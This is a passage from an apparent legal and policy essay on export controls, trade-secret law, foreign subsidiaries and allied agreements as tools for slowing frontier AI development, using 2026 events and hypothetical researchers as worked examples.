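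Both were legally doubtful. Mayer Brown, a law firm, found no precedent for applying the military-intelligence rule to every foreigner regardless of country. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau itself had said that remote use of software was not an export. A customer who types a question into Fable never sees the model's weights or source code, so it is hard to say what technology Anthropic has released. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would hardly have been necessary if the power already existed.

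The order had a stronger legal basis for covering some frontier researchers, because an employee who works directly with the weights has the technology itself. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the cleanest fit for export control and notes that controlling only the weights would affect noncitizen employees but not ordinary users, who never receive them. A better-drafted order could therefore have excluded Jun without affecting any customers.

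The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The government considered this a serious cyber risk. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

Meanwhile, pressure on the department grew. A letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 act requires. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

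Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June he dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign staff and "Anthropic's foreign national employees". The restriction on Fable stayed, so for four days those employees could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable, which had more safeguards. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he lifted all remaining restrictions, including those on deemed exports. Anthropic had by then agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that access returned on 1 July.

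The government can still use these letters. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that they do not necessarily go through the interagency review that licences do. He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass the voluntary process for showing new models to the government (S&P Global, 2026). *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, made a similar point in October.

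An administration that wanted a slowdown could issue a similar order without waiting for Congress. If a laboratory had to keep many of its researchers away from its newest model, work on the next one would slow down, even though no rule limited training. Lawyers opposing the order would be better prepared than they were for the first one. It would also be a crude way to slow development, because it would most affect the laboratories that employ the most foreigners.

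### Keeping knowledge in or pushing people out

Supporters of such rules want to stop foreign researchers from learning secrets they might take home. Just Security, an online law journal, warns that barring them from frontier models would push the best researchers towards foreign competitors. It cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023. A deemed-export rule would reach a smaller share, because that figure includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad. Rozenshtein adds that the rule might exclude the people a laboratory needs to fix the problem that worried the government.

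Both sides are partly right. If Jun loses access, he learns nothing new about the next model, but he still knows everything he knew before and has less reason to stay. Over a few weeks, the rule probably keeps in more knowledge than it drives out, since few people would emigrate over a short interruption and the knowledge they miss is recent. If the rule lasted a year, Jun might well leave. Some of what he knew would be out of date, but a Chinese laboratory could still learn from his years of experience with large training runs.

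Anthropic's foreign staff regained part of their access after two weeks, so the June episode was too short to show whether they would leave, though it gave them a reason to consider it. Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at all US laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

Just Security's alternative is to vet employees according to what they can access. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government blacklists. Those who query unreleased models would get a closer review of their foreign contacts, and the few who could copy raw weights would face the strictest checks. The rules for military technology already work partly this way, since some transfers depend on a person's ties to certain countries and not on nationality alone.

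Under California law, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature of the inquiry and let the candidate ask for the report, which is awkward if the report concerns foreign intelligence. Federal agencies could do that part of the vetting themselves, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with vetting among the support they may offer. The process would still be slow for Chinese nationals who also need a licence.

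### Two designs that spared existing staff

The Biden administration wrote two controls that tried to restrict the export of technology without losing the people who work on it. One, issued in January 2025, put the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, on the control list. Sending these weights anywhere abroad required a licence or an exception. Companies from 18 listed allies, including Britain, France and Japan, could expect approval, while those from everywhere else, including the Gulf states, could expect refusal.

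The control changed little inside the laboratories. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) exempts "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or a listed ally from the deemed-export requirement. The exemption applies regardless of nationality or hiring date, so Jun could have kept working with the weights in San Francisco, though he could not have taken them to Beijing.

The rule did not control a model's weights if the model took less computing power to train than one matching the best published model. The controlled group would therefore shrink as open models improved, since restricting weights achieves little when rivals can download a comparable model. This meant a Chinese company could loosen the American rule by publishing a model stronger than those already available.

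The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Many accounts date the rescission to that announcement, but the weights entry formally remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The regulations therefore still contained this unenforced control when Lutnick shut foreign staff out of Fable in June 2026, and its terms would have allowed them access.

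The bureau used the other design in September 2024, when it put certain quantum computers, along with the technology to develop and produce them, on the control list. The control covered know-how as well as files, so on its own it would have forced companies to take Chinese physicists off the projects they were working on. The bureau therefore issued a general licence, a standing permission that needs no individual application. It let employers keep sharing the technology with foreign staff they already had, but required them to report on those from China and other countries of concern.

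For an AI slowdown, the control on model weights is easier to run and gives researchers little reason to leave, but it doesn't cover what they remember. A copy of the quantum rule would cover unpublished training methods, and the government would find out which foreign researchers had learned them. The effect on those researchers would depend heavily on whether the permission followed the person or the job. If Jun could see controlled methods only at the employer he had when the rule began, he would have a strong reason to stay there, and a startup would have a strong reason to hire Ruth instead.

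### The free-speech limit

Any rule that limits what people may explain to others restricts speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Daniel Bernstein's 1995 lawsuit tested how far that protection goes. As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read. The State Department told him that he needed an arms exporter's licence.

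In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express scientific ideas, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people ask the government's permission before they speak. Courts allow such rules only with strict safeguards, but the encryption rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and denied applicants court review.

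The ruling has less legal force than its reputation suggests, because the appeals court withdrew it that September to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003 without a final ruling on the old rules. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

On this reasoning, a researcher who wanted to publish a paper on a new training method would have a strong claim. Model weights are a harder case because they are billions of computer-generated numbers that nobody reads for ideas, and the 1999 majority stressed that it was not protecting all software. Private technical advice to a foreign employer probably falls between the two. Congress could strengthen a control on AI methods by giving the bureau clear criteria, a short deadline and a duty to justify refusals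 in court. The Fable order, a confidential letter that took effect the same evening, had few of these features.

### Stolen files and remembered skills

Export controls may allow a researcher to take a method to Paris even when the former employer's property rights, such as trade secrets, forbid it. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The prosecution of Linwei Ding shows what the government must prove when it charges someone with taking trade secrets to a rival.

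Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential documents about the company's AI chips and the systems that link them into supercomputers. He pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors counted more than 2,000 pages. While still at Google, he became chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and founded another. He also applied to a Shanghai talent programme, writing that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

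To convict Ding of stealing trade secrets, prosecutors had to show that the documents contained real secrets, that he knowingly took them without permission, and that he meant to benefit someone else and knew the theft would harm Google. To convict him of economic espionage, they had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled. They did not have to prove that any Chinese company had used the files. The defence argued that information open to thousands of Google employees was not secret. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of each crime. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison, and each espionage count up to 15.

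The case against Ding relied on Google's records of the uploads and on files that investigators could compare with the originals. If he had instead read the same documents carefully, resigned and flown to Beijing, investigators might have found no evidence.

Companies have a harder time suing the new employer. In September 2025 Musk's company xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired away staff to obtain source code and other secrets. Hiring a rival's engineers is lawful, even when some of them have taken files, so xAI had to show that OpenAI itself had improperly acquired, used or disclosed its secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 and gave xAI leave to amend it. xAI had alleged that some departing employees took files, but it had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI told them to or used the material.

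The law partly protects engineers' use of what they remember from a former job. A secret formula is still a trade secret after an engineer memorizes it, but general skill belongs to the engineer, and courts have to separate the two. The US federal trade-secret statute forbids judges to block someone from taking a job, and any conditions they impose must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not just on what the person knows. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeals court refused to assume that a manager who joined a competitor would inevitably disclose secrets. In English law, *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986) similarly lets former employees use their skill and general knowledge but not their employer's trade secrets.

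In frontier research, the line between a secret and a skill is blurry. The exact data mix in a training run is a secret, while a sense of which runs will fail is a skill that may be worth more. Much know-how falls between the two, such as knowing that a certain approach does not work at large scale. That knowledge saves a new employer months, and a court could not easily make a researcher forget it.

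### What each researcher could carry

Suppose the Commerce Department requires a licence before anyone releases the weights or unpublished training methods of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to a foreign person or country. The rule also covers transfers within a foreign country, as the January 2025 control and the Fable order did. It has no exemption for staff, but it does not forbid anyone from taking a job.

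All four can take published research and general skills to any employer, but they need the old employer's permission to take its files, weights or trade secrets, even to a company nearby. The table shows what happens to know-how that is too general to be a trade secret but that the new rule controls.

| | US startup | Foreign office of a US firm | Allied laboratory | Chinese or Gulf employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
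| Ruth | Can use it, but needs a licence to teach it to foreign colleagues | Needs a licence to share it | Needs a licence to share it | Would probably not get a licence |
| Kavita | As for Ruth | As for Ruth | As for Ruth | As for Ruth |
| Jun | Can use what he knows, but colleagues need a licence to teach him more | Needs a licence to share it, and colleagues need one to teach him more | Needs a licence to share it | Would probably not get a licence |
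| Owen | Can share it with Americans, but they need a licence to teach him more | Can use what he knows in London, but needs a licence to share it | Needs a licence to share it, even at a British laboratory | Would probably not get a licence |

Ruth could start work in Paris on Monday if she kept quiet about part of what she knows. That would be hard to do and almost impossible to check. Her new colleagues could infer some of it from the experiments she advised against. She also might not always be sure whether she had read a fact in a paper or learned it at work.

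If Kavita surrendered her green card to escape a US-person rule, she would become a foreign person under this one. Her old colleagues would then need a licence to tell her anything new, and what they told her would count as an export to India.

The rule restricts Jun most while he stays in San Francisco and obeys it. He keeps his job and visa but cannot learn about the newest models without a licence, which his employer may wait months for and may not get. In Beijing he would still need permission to pass on what he knows, but US officials would have little chance of finding out what he said or of arresting him for it.

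Owen could escape his employer's own pause by resigning, but the legal controls on his technical knowledge would still apply. What he learned from San Francisco remains US technology even in a British laboratory. A cautious employer there might ask him to promise in writing that he will bring nothing controlled with him, and then hire him for his skill.

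## Foreign offices of US firms

Many frontier researchers work for American laboratories from offices abroad. A ban confined to US soil would probably not reach what a London office does on its own, because US courts presume that a statute applies only within the country. If Congress applied the ban to US companies wherever they operate, its effect on the office would depend on the office's legal form. A branch is part of the US company and would have to stop, but a subsidiary incorporated abroad could usually continue unless the law also covered foreign companies that Americans own.

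### Branches and subsidiaries

A foreign branch is part of the US company. If a San Francisco laboratory trains models in London with staff it hires there in its own name, any duty Congress places on the laboratory applies there too. Most US rules make this explicit. The sanctions on Iran, for example, define a US person to include American companies and their foreign branches.

A subsidiary counts as legally separate from its parent even if the parent owns every share. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court treated the foreign affiliates of American charities as separate foreign organisations, although they shared a name and logo. The same principle applies to American subsidiaries of foreign companies. Appleton's *Dresser Industries* (1984) cites a 1982 ruling that a Japanese company's New York subsidiary was American because it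 was incorporated there.

The big research offices tend to be subsidiaries. Google DeepMind's London laboratory grew out of DeepMind Technologies Limited, an English company that Google bought in 2014 and that files its own accounts with the British company register. Google's Zurich office belongs to Google Switzerland GmbH, a Swiss limited liability company. OpenAI set up a Japanese company, OpenAI Japan G.K., when it opened in Tokyo in 2024, though mainly to serve customers. One building can house staff of several companies in the same group, so the name on an office is weak evidence of who employs the people inside. Owen's employment contract would name his employer.

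### Clauses that cover subsidiaries

Congress can close this gap, and US law already contains three different ways of doing it.

The Cuba sanctions take the bluntest approach to foreign subsidiaries. *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers US citizens, residents and companies, along with any organisation they own or control, "wherever organized or doing business". A US firm's London subsidiary must therefore follow the Cuba rules as if it were American. Indirect ownership also counts. TURBOFAC's *OFAC Case No. CU 2016 334368 1* describes a Chinese company that the Treasury treated as subject to US jurisdiction because an American owned it through a company in the British Virgin Islands.

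The Iran sanctions originally covered branches but not all subsidiaries, according to TURBOFAC's *OFAC IRAN IFSR 31 CFR 561.202*. Congress extended their reach in 2012, and the Treasury added the change to its *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012) that December. Without changing the definition of a US person, the new section forbids a foreign company that Americans own or control to knowingly do business with Iran that an American could not do, and it lets the government fine the American parent if the subsidiary does so. The maximum fine is the greater of $377,700 and twice the value of the transaction. If an AI law copied this formula and a court treated a $140 million chip rental as the transaction, the parent could face a fine of $280 million for a training run in London.

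The *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012) also forbid Americans to approve, finance or facilitate a foreign company's prohibited deal. A parent company may not refer the business to its subsidiary, or change its approval procedures so that the subsidiary can proceed without its consent. For an AI laboratory, these restrictions may matter more than the ownership test. Under a similar rule, a laboratory in San Francisco could not hand a banned training run to its London office, pay for it, or change its procedures so that the London office could approve the run itself.

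The third model comes from the rules on American investment in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies, which require a US parent to "take all reasonable steps" to stop its foreign subsidiary from making a prohibited investment. *Actions of a controlled foreign entity* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists what the Treasury considers: compliance agreements with the subsidiary, the parent's use of its shareholder rights, training and internal reporting, written controls, and audits. Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in December 2025, and HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) reports that revised regulations are due by March 2027.

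| | Cuba | Iran | Outbound investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to obey | The subsidiary | The subsidiary | The parent |
| Ownership that counts | Ownership or control, direct or indirect | At least 50% of the equity, most board seats, or control in practice | More than 50% of shareholder or board votes |
| What the parent risks | Penalties for its own part in a deal | A fine for what the subsidiary did | A penalty if it did too little to prevent the deal |

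These differences would matter for a jointly owned laboratory. If a US company and a French company each held half, the Iran test would cover it, but the main voting test in the investment rules would not.

Such clauses are exceptions. TURBOFAC's *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556* describes the Iran programme as the only one under the main emergency-powers statute that applies most of its prohibitions to American-owned foreign companies. The Cuba rules rest on an older law. Senator Hawley's S. 321, the bill on AI work with China, already includes companies that a US person controls.

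### The pipeline order of 1982

The US government's biggest attempt to control US companies' foreign subsidiaries lasted five months. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted sales of American equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. The State Department opposed extending the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries, at least while it was still asking allies for similar measures, according to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions* (1982). Reagan nevertheless extended them on 18 June 1982 to equipment made by US companies' subsidiaries abroad and to equipment that foreign firms made under American licences, according to his *Statement on the Extension of United States Sanctions* (1982).

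On 2 August the British trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 against the embargo. The Act lets a minister forbid anyone doing business in Britain to comply with damaging foreign measures. Hansard (1982), the record of Parliament, reports that he called the embargo "repugnant in international law" and named four companies that were not to obey it. One, John Brown Engineering, was a British firm that built turbines under licence from General Electric. The other three were American-owned. Cockfield also thought it unfair that the United States went on selling grain to the Soviet Union while its allies gave up their contracts.

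The French government went further and requisitioned the goods. Dresser France, which Dresser Industries of Dallas owned through a company in Liechtenstein, had agreed to supply 21 compressors. On 26 August it shipped the first three to Riga. Appleton recounts that two hours after the ship sailed, the Commerce Department asked for an order cutting the company off from American exports, and got it the same day. Dresser argued that its French staff faced penalties if they defied the requisition. The US government replied that Dresser had encouraged the requisition, and that an American executive with authority to obey the embargo had chosen not to.

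Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, it then refused to deliver because it thought it had to obey the US embargo. The buyer sued.

The district court in The Hague decided *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* on 17 September 1982 and ordered Sensor to deliver. It considered three grounds on which international law might let the United States regulate a company in the Netherlands:

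1. Nationality. A state may regulate its own nationals abroad, but Sensor was Dutch. A 1956 treaty between the two countries treated a company formed under Dutch law as a Dutch company, whoever owned it.
2. Protection. A state may act against foreign conduct that threatens its security or its credit. Disapproval of Soviet policy in Poland did not qualify.
3. Effects. A state may act against conduct abroad that directly harms it at home. Selling geophones to the Soviet Union had no such effect in the United States.

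An AI slowdown would differ little from the geophone case on the first ground. On the second, the United States would have a far better claim to be protecting its security if a training run in London might produce a system that could attack American infrastructure. A European court would still want evidence of the danger, and it might ask why its own government had not banned the run.

American courts never settled whether the law could reach a French company. Dresser twice asked a federal court in Washington to lift the order against it, and Appleton notes that the judge refused both times without deciding that question. By October the Commerce Department had also penalised firms in Italy, Scotland and West Germany.

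Reagan withdrew the whole embargo on 13 November. He said in a radio address that the allies had agreed to approve no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, and to tighten controls on strategic goods (Reagan Library, 1982). France promptly denied that it had agreed to this. Margaret Thatcher welcomed the end of the "heavy penalties" on British firms (Hansard). Appleton judged the embargo an overwhelming failure that had damaged the alliance and would have delayed the pipeline only slightly.

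I would not carry that verdict straight over to AI.

The European firms could defy Washington mainly with goods they had already built or could finish from stock. Dresser France said it already had all the American technology it needed. The turbine makers depended more on American supplies because their machines used General Electric rotors, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) found that only one European licensee, Alsthom of France, was equipped to make those rotors. A London laboratory that already had its own chips would be in Dresser France's position, but if it needed a new shipment every year, it would be closer to the turbine makers' position. A British minister cannot order an American company to send the chips.

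### Courts and blocking laws

Host countries had resisted such orders before 1982. In the mid-1960s the French truck maker Berliet ordered trailers from Fruehauf-France for export to China, which was then under a US embargo. Americans owned most of Fruehauf-France, and under pressure from Washington they told it to cancel. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Berliet accounted for 40% of Fruehauf-France's exports, and if the order was cancelled, damages could exceed five million francs and more than 600 French employees might lose their jobs.

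The French minority directors went to court, and the court directed the company to complete the contract. In May 1965 the Paris court of appeal upheld the appointment of a temporary administrator to run the company. The US Treasury then accepted that the American parent had lost control and took no action against it.

The case depended on French directors willing to sue their majority shareholder. A wholly owned AI subsidiary may have no such directors. An administrator would also have trouble running a laboratory whose models and computing contracts belonged to a parent in California.

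In 1996 the European Union wrote this kind of resistance into a general law, its blocking statute. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with listed foreign laws, bars recognition of foreign judgments based on them, and lets companies sue for the losses those laws cause. The list includes the Cuba and Iran rules described above. Under the European Commission's guidance, the statute protects and binds an American company's EU subsidiary but not its EU branch, which remains subject to US law.

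The EU's blocking statute would not cover an AI slowdown law unless the EU added that law to the statute's list. It also would not help offices in Zurich or Tokyo, which are outside the EU. Britain kept its own version after Brexit, along with the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. Even where the statute applies, companies often follow American law because they decide they have more to lose in America. The French oil company Total gave up its large Iranian gas project in 2018 after the United States restored sanctions, although the EU had just updated the statute to discourage such withdrawals.

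### A London office in three steps

Suppose Congress forbids US persons anywhere from carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, or from supplying money or computing power for one. The definition of a US person includes foreign branches but does not mention subsidiaries. Owen works for the San Francisco company's wholly owned British subsidiary.

| Step | People within US reach | Servers within US reach | Models within US reach |
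|---|---|---|---|
| The parent stops | Everyone in San Francisco, and US persons in London | Those in the US, and those the parent owns or rents abroad | All the parent's models |
| The subsidiary continues | US persons on its staff or board, and managers at the parent | Those of US cloud companies, and any chips under export controls | Weights and methods that came from San Francisco |
| The staff form a British company | US persons who join or fund it | As in the second step | Controlled methods the founders learned from San Francisco |

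The first step is easy to enforce, because the parent and most of its servers are in the United States.

At the second step, the London office can lawfully continue only if it can operate on its own. Americans and green-card holders have to leave the project, and the parent can no longer approve the run, pay for it or send new weights. Owen's team may keep using the models it already has in Britain, subject to the export rules. If the computing contract is in the parent's name, the team needs a different one. Renting from Amazon raises the same question about foreign subsidiaries that the laboratory itself faces, since Amazon serves many European customers through a company in Luxembourg.

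An ownership clause would rule out this step. Under both the Cuba and Iran models, the British subsidiary itself would have to stop the run, and under the Iran model the parent would be penalised if the subsidiary did not. Under the investment model, the parent would have to use its votes to stop the run, replacing the subsidiary's directors if necessary. If a British minister then ordered the subsidiary to carry on, the parent could argue that it had taken every reasonable step. The text of the Iran rules contains no comparable defence.

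At the third step, Owen and his colleagues resign, wait out any non-competes, and start a company they own themselves. None of the three ownership clauses covers this company. The clauses could apply if American investors bought in, and under the Iran test even a minority stake might be enough if the investor controlled the company's policies or hiring.

The new company would start without the models or the code its founders wrote at work, because both belong to their old employer under English law. Renting enough chips for a single run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding salaries, and the founders could not raise that money from US persons.

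Selling the subsidiary would preserve far more of the work. When Congress extended the Iran rules, it spared parents that sold or cut ties with a foreign subsidiary by February 2013. A similar grace period in an AI law would let a US laboratory sell its London office with the staff, code and computing contracts in place. The office would then be an independent frontier laboratory outside Congress's reach, so the drafters of a slowdown would do better to leave out the grace period or restrict what the sale could include.

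### When the parent decides for itself

In a voluntary pause, it matters little whether a foreign office is a branch or a wholly owned subsidiary. A parent that decides to stop training can give both the same instruction, and can replace the subsidiary's directors if they refuse. Blocking laws do not apply, because no foreign government has ordered the pause. The parent can also exempt its London office, so whether researchers there are covered depends on how the pause is worded.

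If Owen's team resigned during a voluntary pause and formed a British company, Americans could join it, California investors could fund it, and US cloud companies could rent it servers.

### What the foreign office offers each researcher

In this example, the law binds Ruth as a US citizen no matter who employs her, so she gains nothing by transferring to London. The transfer would help her only if the law did not apply outside the United States.

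Kavita is in the same position until she surrenders her green card. After that, the London subsidiary would offer her some continuity with her old job, which an unrelated laboratory would not.

The ban no longer covers Jun once he leaves the United States, so the London subsidiary may be his best option outside China. His employer already knows his work and can sponsor his visa, but an ownership clause could close the project a month after he moved.

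Owen doesn't have to move. He can continue his current work if there is no ownership clause and his subsidiary has its own money and servers. An ownership clause would make him choose between different work at the same company and a British startup that begins without the company's old models.

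## Restrictions shared with allies, and agreements that include China

US law would have little power over a British company that Owen and his colleagues formed without American staff, money or servers, but Britain could ban its training runs. Matching laws in allied countries would remove this option, and a global agreement would also cover China. In both cases, national laws would bind individual researchers, and governments would pass those laws at different times.

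### Every ally needs its own law

A declaration by ten governments does not make it a crime to train a model. In Britain, even a ratified treaty creates no offence until Parliament passes a law. Parliament can do that within a week, as it did with the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. The European Union is usually much slower. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it.

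Ministers can often change export controls without a new statute, but those powers mainly cover technology that leaves the country. A company that trains a model in London on British servers exports nothing. Researchers could therefore still move to laboratories in an allied country until that country's own government restricted training there.

### The ASML gap

The Dutch company ASML shows how long that can take between close allies. It makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, and has staff in the Netherlands and the United States. When the US chip rule of October 2022 stopped US persons from supporting advanced Chinese plants, ASML's American managers told employees in the United States not to serve, ship to or support any customer in China until further notice. eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel* quotes the memo, which covered US citizens, green-card holders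 and foreign nationals living in the United States. The memo was circulating on social media by 12 October, and an ASML spokeswoman told Koc (2022) that it was a precaution while the company studied the rule.

The instruction did not apply to a Dutch engineer at ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven. A week later the company said it could still ship its less advanced machines from Europe to China and expected the US measures to affect only about 5% of its order backlog, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022).

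The Dutch government began to require licences for the better of those machines on 1 September 2023, almost 11 months after the e-mail. It let ASML deliver some of them until the end of the year, which is probably why Fortune's *US widens chip controls* (2024) dates the Dutch controls to January 2024, which would make the gap nearly 15 months. The gap had still not fully closed in April 2024, when Washington was reportedly urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing machines they had sold to China before the controls began.

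In the meantime, Chinese customers' share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The company attributed the increase largely to older orders it could finally fill, so fear of the coming controls explains only part of it.

The two governments also never adopted the same restriction. The American rule covered people, while the Dutch rule covered machines and related technology. Allies that agree on the aim of an AI slowdown could differ in the same way, with one banning training runs and another banning only the release of finished models.

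A gap of 11 months would leave time for three consecutive 90-day training runs. Britain could not punish anyone for those runs afterwards, because the European Convention on Human Rights forbids retroactive criminal penalties. Britain could restrict what the company did with the models, but by then the staff would have learned whatever they could from the runs.

Governments could avoid a gap between US and allied restrictions by agreeing on a common starting date. Congress might write a US limit that takes effect only when named allies have passed matching laws. That would keep researchers from moving to London in the interval, but the slowdown would not begin until the last of those allies had acted, and laboratories everywhere would have a reason to rush their largest training runs before then.

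### What European law already covers

The EU's AI Act looks like a ready basis for a restriction shared with allies because it already applies to frontier models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. A company that offers such a model must assess and reduce that risk, and the Commission can also make the company restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

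But these duties apply mainly when a company places a model on the European market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) excludes models used only for scientific research and development. If Ruth joined Mistral in Paris and helped to train a model with 10^26 operations, the Act would affect how Mistral could sell the model but would not cap the size of the training run.

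A company that kept such a model for its own use would be harder to classify. The Act's preamble treats some internal use as equivalent to release, but not if the use isn't essential to providing a product or service to outsiders and doesn't affect anyone's rights. A laboratory might argue that this exception covers a model used only to help design its successor.

To stop researchers from avoiding the restrictions by moving to Paris, the EU would need to add a limit on training. France could probably act sooner on its own, since national security remains a matter for member states. The same work might then be illegal in Paris but still legal in Berlin.

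### Australia's model for people and know-how

Australia has come closer to restricting researchers, though for military work. Two 2024 laws limit what people may do for outsiders but exempt close partners.

Australia's Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act bars anyone without a permit from sharing controlled technology with certain foreigners inside Australia, passing it from one foreign country to another after it has left Australia, or providing certain services connected with military items to foreigners abroad. Most transfers to Britain and the United States need no permit, and citizens of about two dozen other countries benefit from narrower exceptions. The Act took effect in September 2024, but the new offences began the following March to give companies and universities six months to prepare.

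Australia's parliament passed the Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets Act after reports that former Western military pilots were training Chinese pilots. Former defence staff in restricted categories now need permission to work for a foreign military or government body. Other citizens and permanent residents need permission to train such a body in military tactics or technology. Work for the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand is exempt. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison.

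Congress gave Australia a strong reason to legislate by making freer trade in military technology conditional on export controls comparable to America's own. The State Department confirmed in August 2024 that Australia and Britain met that standard. An AI coalition could similarly offer easier access to chips and model weights to any country that adopted the limit.

Neither Australian law stops anyone from doing military research in Australia, however, or for an exempt partner. An AI slowdown has to restrict the work inside the group as well, so an arrangement for researchers would need several further things:

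- One definition of the restricted work, so that a run which is illegal in San Francisco is also illegal in Sydney.
- A rule against helping with such work outside the group. It would have to cover former laboratory staff of any nationality, because a rule for citizens and residents would miss Jun once he left.
- Free exchange of permitted knowledge within the group, including with foreign staff the laboratories already employ.
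- Somebody with the power to decide that a member's law is too weak and to suspend its privileges.

The last point would cause the most trouble. The United States could judge Australia's export controls because it owned much of the technology Australia wanted. Britain and France would be less willing to let the United States judge their AI laws, especially if Congress had not passed a strict one.

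### The legal force of the 2026 initiatives

Nothing that governments or companies agreed in 2026 would stop Owen from continuing in London.

The *Paris Call for AI Safety and Security* has the widest backing among US allies. Six states and ten companies signed it on 9 November, and it remained open to further endorsements, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The list published the next day in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

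Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the promise is only as strict as each country's own rules. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training, but the declaration doesn't specify when they must use them. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

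President Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Kanchwala (2026), it creates no legally binding rules for now, though webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) says it leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not bind US allies or employees who resign from the companies that signed it.

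Amodei's plan for coordination among democracies has even less standing, because it is one chief executive's proposal. In November he narrowed the plan's global step to US talks with China, during which the US would keep its export controls. At the UN Security Council in September, he had suggested starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Such a treaty might be valuable, but it would leave frontier training legal everywhere.

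The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made the broadest appeal. On 23 November he urged member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. He leaves office at the end of December, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so his successor would have to pursue it. The General Assembly can only recommend such a framework. The Security Council can bind every member state, but the United States and China each have a veto.

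Leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding AI safety measures on 21 September, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The next day Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The G20 countries, including China and Russia, agreed in 2026 on non-binding principles for AI, but these favour light regulation and discourage new regulators.

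### States an allied restriction might omit

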